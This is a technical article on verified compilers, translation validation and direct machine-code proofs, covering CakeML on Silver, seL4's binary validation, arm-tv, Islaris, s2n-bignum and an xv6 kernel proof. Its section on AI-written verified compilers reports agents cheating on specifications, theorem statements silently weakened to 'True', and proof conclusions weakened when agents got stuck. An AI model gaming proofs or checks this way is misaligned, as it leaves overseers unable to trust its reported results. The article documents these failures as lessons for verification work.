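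The team put Silver on an FPGA, a chip that users can configure to act as a given circuit, and ran the word counter, a sorting program, a proof checker and the CakeML compiler on it. Sorting a 1,000-line file took a few seconds. Compiling a one-line "hello world" program took about four hours, compared with two or three seconds on a modern Intel processor, so Silver was at least about 5,000 times slower.

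To prove that Silver met CakeML's installation conditions, the team had to examine them closely, and found that the conditions on pointer alignment contradicted each other. This discovery is arguably more useful than the processor. The compiler's published correctness theorem assumed these conditions, and since no machine state could satisfy them, the theorem strictly speaking applied to no machine state. The error was easy to fix and is little evidence about whether the compiler worked, but HOL4 had accepted the theorem and nobody had noticed the contradiction.

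The other concerned the escape clause. Programs stopped unexpectedly when the team first ran them on Silver, because the memory layout and start-up code were slightly wrong. CakeML's start-up checks reported these failures as out-of-memory errors, which the theorem permits. The developers have since changed the start-up code so that it never reports such failures this way.

Most of the remaining trusted base is in the lowest layers. The commercial tool that turns Verilog into an FPGA configuration is unverified, as is the code that connects Silver to the rest of the board. The HOL4 theorem prover and the specification must also be trusted, as in any such project.

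### The assumption that no proof removes

The assumption that the right code is in memory at the start differs from the others. A better-verified hardware tool could replace trust in Verilog synthesis with a proof. But a theorem about B can't show that a particular memory chip holds B at a particular moment, because that is a fact about a physical object and the theorem is true whatever the chip holds.

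Whether the right file is running is easier to isolate as a question on Silver than on a laptop, where it is mixed up with doubts about the compiler, the linker, the operating system and the processor. Silver's theorem removes nearly all of those doubts, but it doesn't establish that the right file is running. In the laboratory, a Python script loaded the code into memory. The script ran under Linux on a separate ARM processor on the same board, and anyone who controlled it could have made the verified processor run any program.

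A verified loader would help only partly. It could check the program's digest before starting it, but then we would have to assume that the right loader is in memory. At some point the evidence has to come from outside the proof, for example from somebody who watched the machine being set up or from hardware that reports what it loaded.

### What this approach costs

Few programmers write Standard ML, and existing C or Rust code has to be rewritten before CakeML can compile it. CakeML also needs a garbage collector, which rules out some low-level uses.

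According to Myreen, the code CakeML produces is broadly comparable in speed to that of three established ML compilers, including OCaml's. Because the comparison is with other ML compilers, a C programmer can learn little from it.

Labour is the largest requirement. The CakeML project has been running since about 2012, and its website credits dozens of contributors. Lööw and colleagues write that just setting up the code around Silver took significantly more work than they had expected. Once the infrastructure exists, each new program takes less work. Lööw's team moved existing verified programs to Silver without redoing the hard parts of the proofs.

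The main change since 2024 is that people are using CakeML as the lower half of compilers for other languages, which partly solves the language problem. *Verifying Device Drivers with Pancake* (2025) presents Pancake, a low-level language for device drivers. Its compiler has two intermediate languages of its own and then joins CakeML's pipeline at WordLang, reusing many of the existing proofs from there to machine code. *Verified VCG and Verified Compiler for Dafny* (2025) does something similar for Dafny, a language in which programmers write specifications alongside their code. PureCake is another example, for a language like Haskell. The CakeML compiler itself now has 8 intermediate languages and a sixth target, Silver.

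Outside interest in Pancake is also growing. The experimental Lean project *evm.asm*, which generates verified RISC-V code for Ethereum, announced in 2026 that it was reconsidering its whole approach because Pancake looked promising.

### Verified compilers written by AI agents

Since early 2026, AI agents have written several verified compilers, which considerably changes how much labour they require. Some of the first were for Ethereum. The Powdr team released yul-compiler, and the investment firm Paradigm followed with a similar project called Solidus. Both concern Yul, an intermediate language between Solidity, Ethereum's main programming language, and bytecode. A bug in an Ethereum compiler led to a theft of more than $50 million in July 2023.

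Paradigm's *Formally Verifying a Compiler Using Automated Research* reports that building Solidus took over 1,700 hours of agent time and about $150,000 at list prices. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 did most of the work. No human read or wrote any of the code, but people decided which changes to the specification were acceptable, because the agents tended to drift or cheat when they decided for themselves. People also rescued the proof at least once, after agents had spent days trying to prove that source and output agree in every state of a detailed outside world. Somebody suggested proving a stronger statement that was easier, in which the outside world can be anything that gives both programs the same answers.

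Under the resulting theorem, the source and the compiled bytecode behave identically apart from details such as gas and memory layout. But the bytecode is almost three times as long as the standard compiler's, the step from Solidity to Yul doesn't exist yet, and Paradigm describes the project as pre-alpha and unaudited. To shorten the bytecode, Paradigm is letting strangers rewrite the compiler. According to its *Beat a Formally Verified Compiler*, any rewrite counts as correct if the same fixed theorem still has a proof. This is a sensible way to use untrusted contributors, though Paradigm expects some of them to find and exploit gaps in the theorem.

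Axon compiles a small language resembling Fortran to 64-bit ARM assembly. *Testing, Credible Compilation, and Verification in the Axon Verified Compiler in Lean* (Rinard, 2026) describes how Claude Code wrote the whole compiler in 34 days under Rinard's supervision, including about 31,000 lines of theorems and proofs. Besides proving refinement, Claude proved that the compiler succeeds on every well-formed program, which rules out a useless compiler that rejects everything. On 24 standard numerical benchmarks, Axon's code was on average 2.18 times slower than code from GNU's Fortran compiler at optimisation level 2, partly because Axon checks array bounds.

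The proofs let Rinard skip reading the verified code, but he still had to rely on about 200 lines defining the source language, 500 lines modelling the processor, and an unproved parser and assembly printer. He scanned these and thought them plausible, but did not audit them rigorously. The processor model is wrong in at least one place. It treats the fused multiply-add instruction as a multiplication and then an addition, with rounding after each, but the processor rounds only once. So when Axon's optimiser fuses the two operations, the program's results can change slightly, and the proof doesn't rule this out. Testing caught the compiler using a register that macOS reserves for itself, a problem the model could not express.

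The largest project so far is a translation of the verified core of CompCert 3.17 from Rocq to Lean, which Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *CompCert4Lean* took about six weeks. One expert directed thousands of agent sessions, which used at least 83.5 billion tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write), and the agents completed all 4,908 proofs on the list. Only three of the expert's 1,071 messages gave technical direction, though the agents had the finished original to work from.

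Early on, an audit by other agents found that 1,091 translated theorem statements had become `True`. Lean accepts a proof of `True` at once, so the errors had gone unnoticed. Rinard saw milder versions of this with Axon, when Claude got stuck on hard proofs and weakened the conclusion or added an assumption. These errors can happen without a hostile author. Wang and colleagues spent about 59% of their tokens on reviewing and repairing definitions and statements.

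There is no proof that the Lean statements match the Rocq ones. The best evidence comes from tests on 18,807 programs, in which the two compilers produced identical intermediate code after each of nine stages. The tests also caught every planted error. They check the compiler's code but not its theorems, for which the reviews are the only evidence. In the final inventory review, 25 of 166 units still had no accepted result, and the expert decided to go ahead after a limited repair and recheck.

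Most of this matters less to anyone who can read the top-level theorem. A wrong lemma in the middle can't make a false conclusion provable, so it is enough to read the final theorem and the definitions of C and assembly that it uses. This also makes it reasonable to let agents keep changing the compiler. In a later trial, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had 24 hours to make the compiled programs faster. It added loop unrolling and two other optimisations with proofs, and the test programs ran in 11.7% less time than with the original CompCert. The final theorem and its assumptions stayed the same. Wang and colleagues caution that Astra tuned its changes on those same test programs.

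Neither Axon nor CompCert4Lean carries the proof as far down as CakeML does. Both theorems stop at assembly, and both compilers are Lean programs compiled by Lean's own unproved compiler. CompCert4Lean also depends on new unproved code that passes data between the Lean core and the parts of CompCert still written in OCaml.

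## Can one compilation be checked instead of the whole compiler?

A verified compiler comes with a proof about every program it accepts, but most users only need a guarantee about one. Translation validation leaves the compiler alone and checks what it produced. For one particular source program S₀ and its compiled version A₀, it tries to establish CompCert's conclusion:

If S₀ is safe, then Beh(A₀) ⊆ Beh(S₀).

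Unlike CompCert's theorem, this statement does not mention the compiler. If the check succeeds, it does not matter whether A₀ came from GCC, a compromised compiler, or an AI model that writes assembly directly. However, every new build needs its own check.

Amir Pnueli, Michael Siegel and Eli Singerman proposed the method under this name in 1998, as a practical alternative to proving compilers correct. George Necula applied it to an optimising compiler in 2000. The idea appeared earlier in Hanan Samet's 1975 Stanford dissertation, which was about automatically proving that optimised code is a correct translation. CompCert's check on register allocation is a small case of the same method. Leroy proved that checker correct, but the larger validators described below have no such proof.

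### Two programs in one language

The best-known target is seL4, a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that keeps other programs apart. Its developers had already used Isabelle to prove, in over 200,000 lines, that the kernel's C code meets its specification. *Translation Validation for a Verified OS Kernel* (Sewell, Myreen and Klein, 2013) extended this result from about 9,500 lines of C to the 11,736 instructions that GCC 4.5.1 generated from them.

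C and ARM machine code are too different to compare directly, so the tool translates both into a simple graph language. A function in this language is a set of numbered nodes. Each node assigns a value to a variable, branches to one of two next nodes, or calls another function. The two endpoints are Ret, for a normal return, and Err, for a forbidden operation.

On the C side, the tool starts from the same Isabelle definition of the kernel's code as the original proof. A parser that has not itself been proved correct produced that definition from the C text. Because both proofs use the parser's output, a misreading by the parser can't make them about different versions of the code. The misreading would show up as a mismatch with the binary.

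The translation to a graph makes C's hidden arithmetic explicit. For instance, `p = p->right`, which moves to the right-hand branch of a tree, becomes p := Mem[p + 4], because the field `right` is four bytes into the structure. A test before this node checks that p is aligned and not zero, with a path to Err if the test fails. The original seL4 proof showed that the kernel always passes such tests. This satisfies the condition that S₀ is safe, so the validator can assume that the C program never reaches Err. Another Isabelle proof shows that the graph refines the C definition.

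The binary side uses decompilation into logic. An ordinary decompiler guesses at source code, but this one, by Myreen, produces a mathematical function and a HOL4 proof that the machine code computes it. Sewell and colleagues illustrate it with a function that averages two unsigned numbers:

```c
uint avg (uint i, uint j) {
  return (i + j) / 2;
}
```

GCC turns this into three ARM instructions:

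```
e0810000   add r0, r1, r0   // r0 = r1 + r0
e1a000a0   lsr r0, r0, #1   // shift r0 right by one bit
e12fff1e   bx  lr           // return
```

For each instruction, the decompiler uses an instruction-set model from Cambridge to prove what the instruction does to the machine's state. It then chains these results together and reads off a function:

avg(r0, r1) = (r1 + r0) >>> 1

The accompanying theorem is that if the processor is about to execute these 12 bytes, with the arguments in r0 and r1, it will reach the return address with avg(r0, r1) in r0. Because the theorem contains the bytes themselves, it covers the work of the assembler and linker, which CompCert's proof leaves out.

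The stack makes this harder. A function with many arguments or local variables keeps some of them in memory, but the seL4 definition of C treats local variables as separate from memory. The decompiler has to work out which instructions access the stack and prove that they don't interfere with anything else. It can do this only because the C parser forbids programs to take the address of a local variable. (The paper's example here is an average of eight numbers, and it has a misprint that the tool would have caught. The C code divides by 2 and the machine code divides by 8.)

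### Proving that the graphs agree

The tool then compares the graphs one function at a time. In *A Deep Dive into seL4's Binary Verification Story*, a talk at the annual seL4 summit, Spinale (2025) describes what the tool must prove. If a C function and its compiled version start with the same memory and arguments, and the C function does not reach Err, then the compiled version must return the same result, leave memory in the same state, avoid Err, and restore the registers its caller relies on.

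An SMT solver does most of the work. This is a program that decides whether any values can make a given formula true, where the formula may involve fixed-width numbers and arrays. For `avg`, the tool asks for 32-bit values such that

i = r0, j = r1 and (i + j) / 2 ≠ (r1 + r0) >>> 1.

If the solver answers that there are none, the functions agree on all 2⁶⁴ pairs of inputs.

The C function and the machine code agree even where `avg` is wrong. If i and j are both 2³¹, their sum wraps around to 0, so both versions return 0 instead of 2³¹. Finding that mistake is part of proving the source correct.

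When one function calls another, the tool assumes that the C and compiled versions of the called function return equal results for equal inputs. It proves this assumption separately.

Loops need more care because a solver can only reason about a fixed number of steps. If a loop runs at most four times, the tool can ask the solver to confirm that a fifth visit is impossible and then treat the loop as straight-line code. Otherwise it needs an induction. Take this loop, which adds up an array of four-byte numbers:

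```c
for (i = 0; i < n; i++) s += a[i];
```

A compiler may get rid of i and instead move a pointer p through the array, with the running total in a register r. The tool has to find a point in each loop where the two executions line up, and a relation between their variables at that point. Here the relation would be

p = a + 4i and r = s.

The relation holds at the start, when i = 0 and p = a. If it holds at one visit, it also holds at the next, because the C code adds 1 to i, the binary adds 4 to p, and both add the same number to the total. The tool also has to show that whenever the binary repeats the loop, the C code does too.

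The tool finds such relations largely by trial and error. In seL4, the first plausible candidate worked for 33 of 43 loops. The other ten took 15 attempts on average, and one took 84. A bad guess does no harm, because a separate phase rechecks the final argument with the solvers. Pnueli and colleagues had recommended this split between search and checking, but Sewell and colleagues implemented it only partially. The two phases share some code, and the checker does not verify that the search phase copied called functions into their callers correctly.

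### How much of the kernel passed

Sewell and colleagues ran the tool on the kernel at two of GCC's optimisation levels.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions in the binary | 11,736 | 12,299 |
| Pairs of functions to compare | 260 | 225 |
| Proved | 234 | 145 |
| Tried without success | 0 | 18 |
| Abandoned as unsupported | 26 | 62 |
| Time spent on proofs | 59 min | 4 h 23 min |

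The times are for a single processor core, and decompilation took another six to eight hours.

At level 1, the tool handled every function that the original seL4 proof covered. Of the 26 functions it could not handle, 21 control the hardware directly, three are start-up functions with nested loops, and two belong to an optional fast path that includes hardware operations. At level 2, GCC copied hardware operations into many more functions, so the tool could not handle those either. This matters in practice because seL4 normally uses level 2, and level 1 makes system calls 15–20% slower.

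The tool found no compiler bugs. The seL4 team already knew of some GCC bugs and had worked around them, so the result is weak evidence about GCC in general.

Like the original proof, the validation omits the kernel's assembly routines and its volatile accesses, which are reads and writes that control devices. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* gives current totals of about 340 lines of ARM assembly and 1,200 lines of boot code. The validation also covers only the binary as stored in the file. Sewell and colleagues assume that the code and data are in the expected places when the kernel starts, so the loader must still be trusted.

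### Why the seL4 team did not use CompCert

The seL4 team also tried CompCert on the kernel, since it would seem to offer the same guarantee with much less work. In the comments on *seL4 on RISC-V Verified to Binary Code* (2021), a blog post from the seL4 project, its author, microkerneldude, objects that CompCert is much worse than GCC at optimising systems code. He also cites the front-end bugs that Csmith found, although CompCert's developers have since verified more of the front end.

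A forum answer, *Compiling seL4 with CompCert*, adds that the two projects' proofs could not have been combined. CompCert's proof is in Rocq and seL4's is in Isabelle, and the two systems use different logics. They also have separate definitions of C, which might disagree. Sewell and colleagues thought this most likely where kernel code deliberately breaks the C standard. They considered proving that the definitions agree, but Isabelle's definition describes seL4's code rather than C in general, so each program would have needed a new proof. That would have removed the main advantage of a verified compiler.

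Validation works better for code that breaks the C standard's rules. The standard lets a compiler assume that a program doesn't use the same memory as two incompatible types at once. seL4's fast routine for filling memory breaks this rule, so the standard doesn't restrict how GCC compiles it. In principle, GCC could have reordered the writes and corrupted the kernel's data. The refinement proof for the functions involved is evidence that it didn't, at least in the binary that the tool checked.

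Adding an optimisation to CompCert means proving it correct. A validator can accept an optimisation that the validator's developers didn't know about, provided its search finds an argument that the compiled code matches the source. But the validator has to run again for every build, and checking seL4's builds took most of a working day in 2013.

Critics of the seL4 team's approach usually object that validation replaces one piece of trusted software with several others. Users no longer have to trust GCC or the linker, but they must trust the ARM model, HOL4, Isabelle, the comparison tool and two SMT solvers, Z3 and SONOLAR. The seL4 project accepts that the solvers give less assurance than Isabelle and HOL4. In 2013, the step from decompiled functions to graphs was also unproved. *Proving compilation correctness*, a page by Trustworthy Systems, the Sydney research group that built the comparison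 tool, describes a decompiler that now proves this step.

The three parts of the argument are still in three different systems. Sewell says in his doctoral thesis, *Translation Validation for Verified, Efficient and Timely Operating Systems* (2017), that they fit together logically, although no single tool contains the whole theorem. He also rebuilt part of the comparison tool's logic in Isabelle, which confirmed that the tool's basic reasoning is sound.

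As with bugs in Rocq, a hostile author is a greater danger than an accident. An accident would require GCC and the validator to be wrong about the same function, whereas a hostile author could find a bug in the solver and then write a binary to exploit it. Having the solver output a proof that Isabelle or HOL4 can recheck would reduce this risk. Sewell and others showed in 2011 how to do this for Z3's proofs about fixed-width numbers.

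### Which seL4 binaries have a proof today

The microkerneldude post announced in May 2021 that a team around Matthew Brecknell and Zoltan Kocsis had extended the proof to 64-bit RISC-V processors, the first such proof for a 64-bit operating-system kernel. The move from 32 bits made the solvers' problems much harder because the number of possible values grows exponentially with the word size.

Five years later, seL4's *Verified Configurations* lists nine combinations of processor and settings, and only one has "binary correctness" among its verified properties. That configuration is for the Sabre Lite, a board with a 32-bit ARMv7 processor, and excludes support for floating-point arithmetic and virtual machines. The RISC-V entry lists functional correctness, integrity and confidentiality, but not binary correctness. However, a diagram in a 2026 talk from the project, Zhao's *Mechanising Local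 Rely-Guarantee Reasoning over the seL4 Trace Monad*, appears to show a translation proof for RISC-V too. The configurations list is the better guide for choosing a kernel because it names the exact build settings.

Even a Sabre Lite kernel does not get the guarantee automatically. According to seL4's list of known caveats, users must still assume that the compiler and linker are correct unless they also run the binary verification tools. Changing GCC's version or settings produces a new binary, which the old result does not cover.

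Maintenance may explain why the list is so short. In September 2025, Spinale described work to update the tool to match changes in seL4 and GCC. He was rewriting it with Cloud Haskell, a framework for running a program across many computers, and had completed the checking phase but not the search phase. He listed scalability, 64-bit ARM and optimisation level 2 as goals. The 2026 summit programme (seL4, 2026) includes a poster by Spinale on strengthening and generalising the tools, but its abstract gives no figures for larger programs or higher optimisation levels.

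### Checking LLVM's output with arm-tv

Safety-critical projects often keep the same compiler version for a product's whole life because engineers know its faults and how to avoid them. *Translation Validation for LLVM's AArch64 Backend* (Berger, Briles and colleagues, 2025) reports that an architect at a large car manufacturer told one of its authors he would rather use LLVM's latest development version. That conversation led to arm-tv, a tool that checks the last stage of LLVM's compilation for 64-bit ARM processors.

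In LLVM, clang first turns C into an intermediate language called LLVM IR. An optimiser rewrites the IR, and a back end then turns it into assembly. An existing tool, Alive2, could already check whether one piece of IR refines another, and arm-tv builds on it:

1. It runs LLVM's back end on a function to get assembly.
2. It "lifts" the assembly back into IR, using variables to stand for the processor's registers, flags and stack.
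3. It runs LLVM's optimiser to simplify the lifted code.
4. It asks Alive2, which uses Z3, whether the simplified code refines the original IR.

Lifting is delicate because some operations are undefined in IR but defined on the processor. ARM's division instruction returns 0 when the divisor is 0, but division by zero is undefined in IR, so the lifted code has to test for zero before it divides. In one example, a division and a return became 313 IR instructions, which the optimiser cut to about ten.

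The tool also checks the conventions that let separately compiled functions work together. It confirms that a function restores the registers its caller needs. It also puts arbitrary values in any register the function shouldn't rely on, so code that works only when such a register happens to contain 0 will fail.

One of the bugs shows what this can catch. A small IR program loads 16 bytes from address p, replaces the byte at position k, and writes all 16 back. LLVM compiled this to a single instruction that stores one byte at address p + k. That optimisation is valid when k is between 0 and 15. For a larger k, the IR allows the 16 bytes to end up with useless contents, but it does not allow writes anywhere else. The compiled code overwrote unrelated memory, which an attacker who controlled k might have been able to exploit. After Berger and colleagues reported the bug, LLVM's developers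 made the compiled code keep only the lowest four bits of k. An ordinary test would have found the bug only if it used an out-of-range k and somebody noticed the damage and traced it back.

Between April 2022 and July 2025, Berger and colleagues found 45 bugs that made LLVM produce wrong code, and 39 of them now have fixes. Most came from running arm-tv on randomly generated or altered programs. None came from SPEC CPU 2017, a standard collection of benchmark programs, which suggests that typical code seldom triggers them.

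Large functions are arm-tv's main weakness. With a limit of ten minutes each, 3.1% of checks on functions from LLVM's own tests timed out, compared with 40% for SPEC, whose functions are longer and use pointers more heavily. In IR, each pointer belongs to a particular object, but in assembly a pointer is just a number that could refer to anything in memory, so the solver has to consider all the possibilities. At first this made Alive2 so slow that it sometimes failed on functions with only two memory operations. Better encodings have since fixed the worst slowdowns, but they reduced SPEC timeouts only from 43% to 40%.

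Alive2 does not support unbounded loops either, so arm-tv can't prove anything about a loop that may run any number of times. It also excludes inline assembly, code with several threads, and functions that take a variable number of arguments. The loop restriction alone would rule out arm-tv for lean-zip, because a compressor has to loop over data of any length. Even without that restriction, arm-tv would not check how clang interprets the C or how the program is linked, because it starts from IR and stops at assembly.

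Users of arm-tv also have to trust a lot of code. Berger and colleagues originally avoided LLVM's optimiser, but writing their own simplifications made the tool complicated and hard to debug. They accept that using the optimiser adds a "massive amount of code" to the trusted base, and a bug in that code could in principle hide a bug in the back end. This is reasonable for a tool used so far mainly to find bugs, but less so for one that has to show that a hostile author's binary can be trusted.

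### When correct code fails the check

A validator may reject a correct translation because the solver ran out of time, the search missed the right argument, or the validator's rules are wrong.

seL4's 18 failures at optimisation level 2 were mostly of the second kind. GCC had unrolled loops or moved work out of them, and the tool couldn't find points where the two versions lined up. Sometimes there are none. If the compiler moves a write to memory from inside a loop to after it, the two versions' memories may differ throughout the loop and agree only at the end.

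A failure of this kind can't let wrong code through, but it can delay a release. The developers can then lower the optimisation level, improve the validator or change the source. Sewell and colleagues had to retune their stack analysis each time they switched to another version of GCC, and they made a few changes to seL4 itself. Some of its structures contained padding, unused bytes that the compiler may set to any value. The tool could not represent this, so they enlarged some fields to remove the padding. They also rewrote a function that had so many possible paths that the solvers never finished.

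When arm-tv rejects a function, it supplies a counterexample, a specific set of inputs and memory contents for which the two versions behave differently. This makes the rejection much easier to investigate, but the counterexample depends on how the validator interprets the rules. In one case, a function took a one-bit argument, and LLVM's documentation and ARM's conventions differed on how to fill the rest of the 32-bit register. LLVM's default mode followed one rule, while arm-tv and another of LLVM's modes followed the other, so arm-tv reported a miscompilation. LLVM's developers decided that the default mode was right and changed the other mode, and Berger and colleagues changed arm-tv.

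## Can the machine code be proved directly?

A verified compiler or a validator extends a theorem about source code to the machine code. People can also skip the source and prove directly that the machine code meets the specification. This removes the compiler, assembler and linker from the trusted base, because the proof doesn't depend on how the bytes were produced. Undefined behaviour in C no longer matters either, but users have to trust the instruction-set model.

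### A theorem about twelve bytes

The three ARM instructions that GCC produced for `avg`, the averaging function, are few enough to work through in full. Myreen and Davis (2016), in *A Verified Lisp Implementation for A Verified Theorem Prover*, describe such code with Hoare triples, written {P} c {Q}. P describes the machine before the code c runs, and Q describes it afterwards. The definition is:

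{P} c {Q} holds if, for every machine state s and every r, whenever (P ∗ r ∗ code c) is true of s, (Q ∗ r ∗ code c) is true after some number of steps.

The symbol ∗ splits the state into parts that don't overlap. Since r can be any fact about the rest of the machine, the definition requires the code to leave everything outside P alone. Since "code c" appears on both sides, the instructions must still be in memory, unchanged, at the end.

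The instruction-set model yields one triple for each instruction. R0 and R1 are registers, PC is the address of the next instruction, and LR is the register that holds the return address.

```
{ R0 i ∗ R1 j ∗ PC p }   p:   e0810000   { R0 (i+j) ∗ R1 j ∗ PC (p+4) }
{ R0 x ∗ PC (p+4) }      p+4: e1a000a0   { R0 (x >> 1) ∗ PC (p+8) }
{ LR a ∗ PC (p+8) }      p+8: e12fff1e   { LR a ∗ PC a }
```

To chain them, take x to be i + j, and let r carry along the registers that a triple doesn't mention. The result is a theorem about all 12 bytes:

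```
{ R0 i ∗ R1 j ∗ LR a ∗ PC p }
p: e0810000 e1a000a0 e12fff1e
{ R0 ((i+j) >> 1) ∗ R1 j ∗ LR a ∗ PC a }
```

Neither C nor GCC appears in it. Anyone with a file can compare the file's instructions with the middle line.

The theorem doesn't yet establish that the function returns the average, because + here is 32-bit addition, which drops any carry. Since `avg` returns 0 when both inputs are 2³¹, nobody can prove that R0 ends up as (i + j)/2, rounded down, for all inputs. With the extra precondition

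i + j < 2³²

there is no carry to lose, and the proof goes through. No weaker condition would do. Whenever i + j is 2³² or more, the addition loses exactly 2³², and the answer is exactly 2³¹ too small.

We then have to prove that every caller's numbers meet the condition. Alternatively, we can replace the two original instructions with e0910000, which adds and also records the carry, and e1a00060, which shifts right and puts the recorded carry into the top bit. The function is then correct for all inputs. The new code needs its own theorem, even though it differs from the old code in only three bits.

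Myreen used the same kind of triple for Jitawa, a Lisp system of 7,423 x86 instructions that can run a theorem prover. A program copied the bytes from the HOL4 theorem into an assembly file that was just a list of numbers. For an earlier Lisp interpreter, he put a C wrapper around the proved bytes, compiled the result with GCC, and looked at a hex dump to check that GCC hadn't altered them. This is the right check, though a crude one. For Jitawa, we still have to assume that the x86 model, the wrapper, the operating system and the hardware are correct.

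### Where instruction-set models come from

For a long time, most verification projects wrote their own models of the instruction set, which typically covered only a fragment of it and had little testing against real processors. *Islaris* (Sammler, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) instead uses two much fuller models in Sail, a language for describing instruction sets. The Arm model is generated automatically from the one Arm uses internally, and its developers tested it on Arm's validation suite. Researchers wrote the RISC-V model by hand, and RISC-V International, which maintains that standard, adopted it as the official formal specification. Both models are complete enough to boot an operating system.

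Who wrote the model of the processor matters a lot when the author of a proof is not trusted. An author who also writes the model can make a false claim provable by slightly misdescribing one instruction, and few readers would notice. This is much harder with a model that a standards body publishes and other people use.

The drawback of the Sail models is their size. The Arm model has 113,000 lines and the RISC-V model 14,000. The Arm instruction `add sp, sp, 64`, which adds 64 to the stack pointer, takes one line in some handwritten models but 146 lines across nine functions in Sail. The Sail code also handles subtraction, computes status flags that this instruction discards, and chooses between several stack pointers, because Arm has one for each privilege level. Loading a single byte involves over 2,000 lines. In Rocq, expanding even a simple definition from the Arm model can take unreasonably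 long or never finish.

Islaris avoids this problem in two stages. First, a tool called Isla takes one instruction, together with facts about the machine such as "this code runs at the hypervisor's privilege level", and uses an SMT solver to discard every part of the model that those facts rule out. The `add` above is reduced to reading one particular stack pointer, adding 64, writing the result back, and advancing the program counter by four bytes. Without the facts, there would be five cases. The user then proves properties of these short descriptions in Rocq, and must also prove there that the assumed facts hold.

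In one example, GCC compiled a loop that copies bytes to eight Arm instructions. The user supplied the loop invariant, which is that after m rounds the first m bytes are in place and the rest of the destination is unchanged. The user also supplied a few hints and some reasoning about lists. Islaris did the rest of the proof, and its main automated stage took nine seconds.

The trusted base also includes Isla and the solver. For RISC-V, users can have Rocq recheck Isla's output against the full model, but the Arm model's size makes this difficult. Islaris also assumes a single thread with address translation off, and Sammler and colleagues tried it only on small pieces of code. One piece came from pKVM, a hypervisor that Google is developing. The code depends on an offset that is known only once the hypervisor is in memory, so they proved it correct for any offset. A theorem about bytes can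 therefore cover many byte strings, if somebody works out in advance which parts will vary.

### Amazon's cryptographic routines

The most widely used code with proofs of this kind is probably s2n-bignum, a library for arithmetic on very large integers. It is part of Amazon Web Services' implementation of TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic. Its developers write the routines in ARM and x86 assembly to make them fast and to depend on fewer build tools. *Relational Hoare Logic for Realistically Modelled Machine Code* (Mazzucato, Mohamed and colleagues, 2025) reports 1,013 proved properties of 615 routines for RSA and several elliptic curves. The proofs are 860,000 lines long and written in HOL Light, a relative of HOL4.

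Each theorem has the form ensures(P, Q, F), which means that from any state in P, every possible execution eventually reaches a state in Q and changes only what F allows. The theorem has to cover every possible execution because x86 leaves some results undefined. After a multiplication, for example, the sign flag may be 0 or 1, and the proof has to work for both.

The program is part of P, which requires that a particular string of bytes is in memory and that the processor is about to execute the first of them. The model itself decodes those bytes into instructions, so the theorem is about the assembler's output, not the text the developers wrote. The theorem also applies to a shipped library if the library contains the same bytes, which somebody still has to check.

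Proofs at this level can also cover timing, which refinement from source code doesn't preserve. Mazzucato and colleagues extend the model to list the address and size of each memory access and the start and destination of each branch. A routine is constant-time if any two runs with the same public inputs produce the same list, whatever the secrets are. A password check that stops at the first wrong byte fails this test because it leaves its loop at different points for different passwords. Mazzucato and colleagues proved that several routines are constant-time, including one for modular inversion.

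The event list stands in for real time, which no instruction-set model predicts. The time division takes often depends on the data, so the model leaves the effect of division unspecified in these case studies. The event list is a reasonable substitute as long as the remaining instructions take the same time for all data.

Fast assembly is hard to verify, so the library also has slower versions that are easier to prove correct. Mazzucato and colleagues prove that a fast routine and its slow counterpart give equal results for equal inputs, so the slow routine's correctness theorem also holds for the fast one. Unlike seL4's validator, their method compares two pieces of machine code, and a developer can apply it one optimisation at a time.

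### A whole operating system

Until 2026, nobody had directly proved the machine code of a complete Unix-like kernel correct. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026, revision dated 11 October) reports such a proof for xv6, a small teaching system from MIT. The kernel's 6,657 lines of C and assembly compile to 8,725 RISC-V instructions. Claude Code agents wrote most of the proof's roughly 1.6 million lines of Rocq. The project took 102 days, including the design of MachCSL, the framework that the proof uses. It cost less than $3,000 in subscriptions, plus the rental of some computers.

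The main theorem concerns two files that `make` produces in the xv6 source directory. One is the kernel in ELF format, and the other is the initial disk image. Roughly:

If memory holds the bytes of this kernel at every power-on, and the disk holds the bytes of this image at the first power-on, then every execution of the modelled computer maintains the kernel's invariants.

The modelled computer has eight cores and a disk controller that writes to memory on its own. Interrupts can arrive at any moment, and the power can fail in the middle of an instruction. The invariants imply that no program can corrupt the kernel's memory and that the file system stays consistent after a crash. seL4's binary verification had to leave out the functions that control the hardware. The xv6 proof includes such functions, along with the boot code and all the assembly, because the Sail model describes page tables,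 privilege levels and interrupts.

A second theorem covers what a user sees at the console. If the user types `echo hello world`, the system can print only `hello world` or one of a few listed errors. This required proofs about the compiled shell and six other programs on the disk. The theorem doesn't cover console output if the user does something destructive, such as overwriting the shell, but the kernel's invariants still hold.

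Since GCC is outside the trusted base, the proof has to justify whatever GCC did. In one place, the C code needs the distance δ between two addresses divided by 360, the size of one process record. GCC avoided the division and computed

(δ >> 3) × M mod 2⁶⁴, where M = 0x4fa4fa4fa4fa4fa5.

The shift divides by 8. M is the number for which 45 × M = 1 (mod 2⁶⁴), so multiplying by M undoes a multiplication by 45. If δ is 720, the shift gives 90, and 90 × M = 2 × 45 × M = 2. This works only if δ is a multiple of 360, which it always is here.

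### Reasoning about eight cores at once

With eight cores and several devices acting at once, events can happen in an enormous number of orders. MachCSL uses concurrent separation logic to avoid considering each order separately. In this logic, a proof about a piece of code requires ownership of the memory that the code changes, and no two proofs can have exclusive ownership of the same location at the same time.

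Suppose a lock protects a counter. While the lock is free, the lock's invariant owns the counter. The specification of `acquire` transfers ownership to the caller, and the specification of `release` requires the caller to return it. In between, the machine code loads the counter, adds 1 and stores it, and the proof can treat these three instructions as if no other core existed.

Ordinary Hoare triples don't quite fit a kernel, because a kernel never finishes. Each specification in MachCSL therefore has the form "it is safe to keep running from here, provided that it is safe to keep running from the return address". The caller's proof establishes the second part. This chain of proofs ends at the address where the cores start executing at power-on.

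An "adequacy" theorem then turns all of this into a statement about the modelled computer that doesn't mention ownership. Its proof has to establish every invariant from the actual bytes of the two files, so contradictory invariants can't go unnoticed, as they did in CakeML's installation conditions. This requirement exposed one of the bugs. Kernel messages and user programs both wrote to the serial port, each under its own rules. Each path had a valid proof, but the adequacy theorem could not give both paths the same device, and together they could in fact overflow its buffer.

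### Errors in the kernel and in the model

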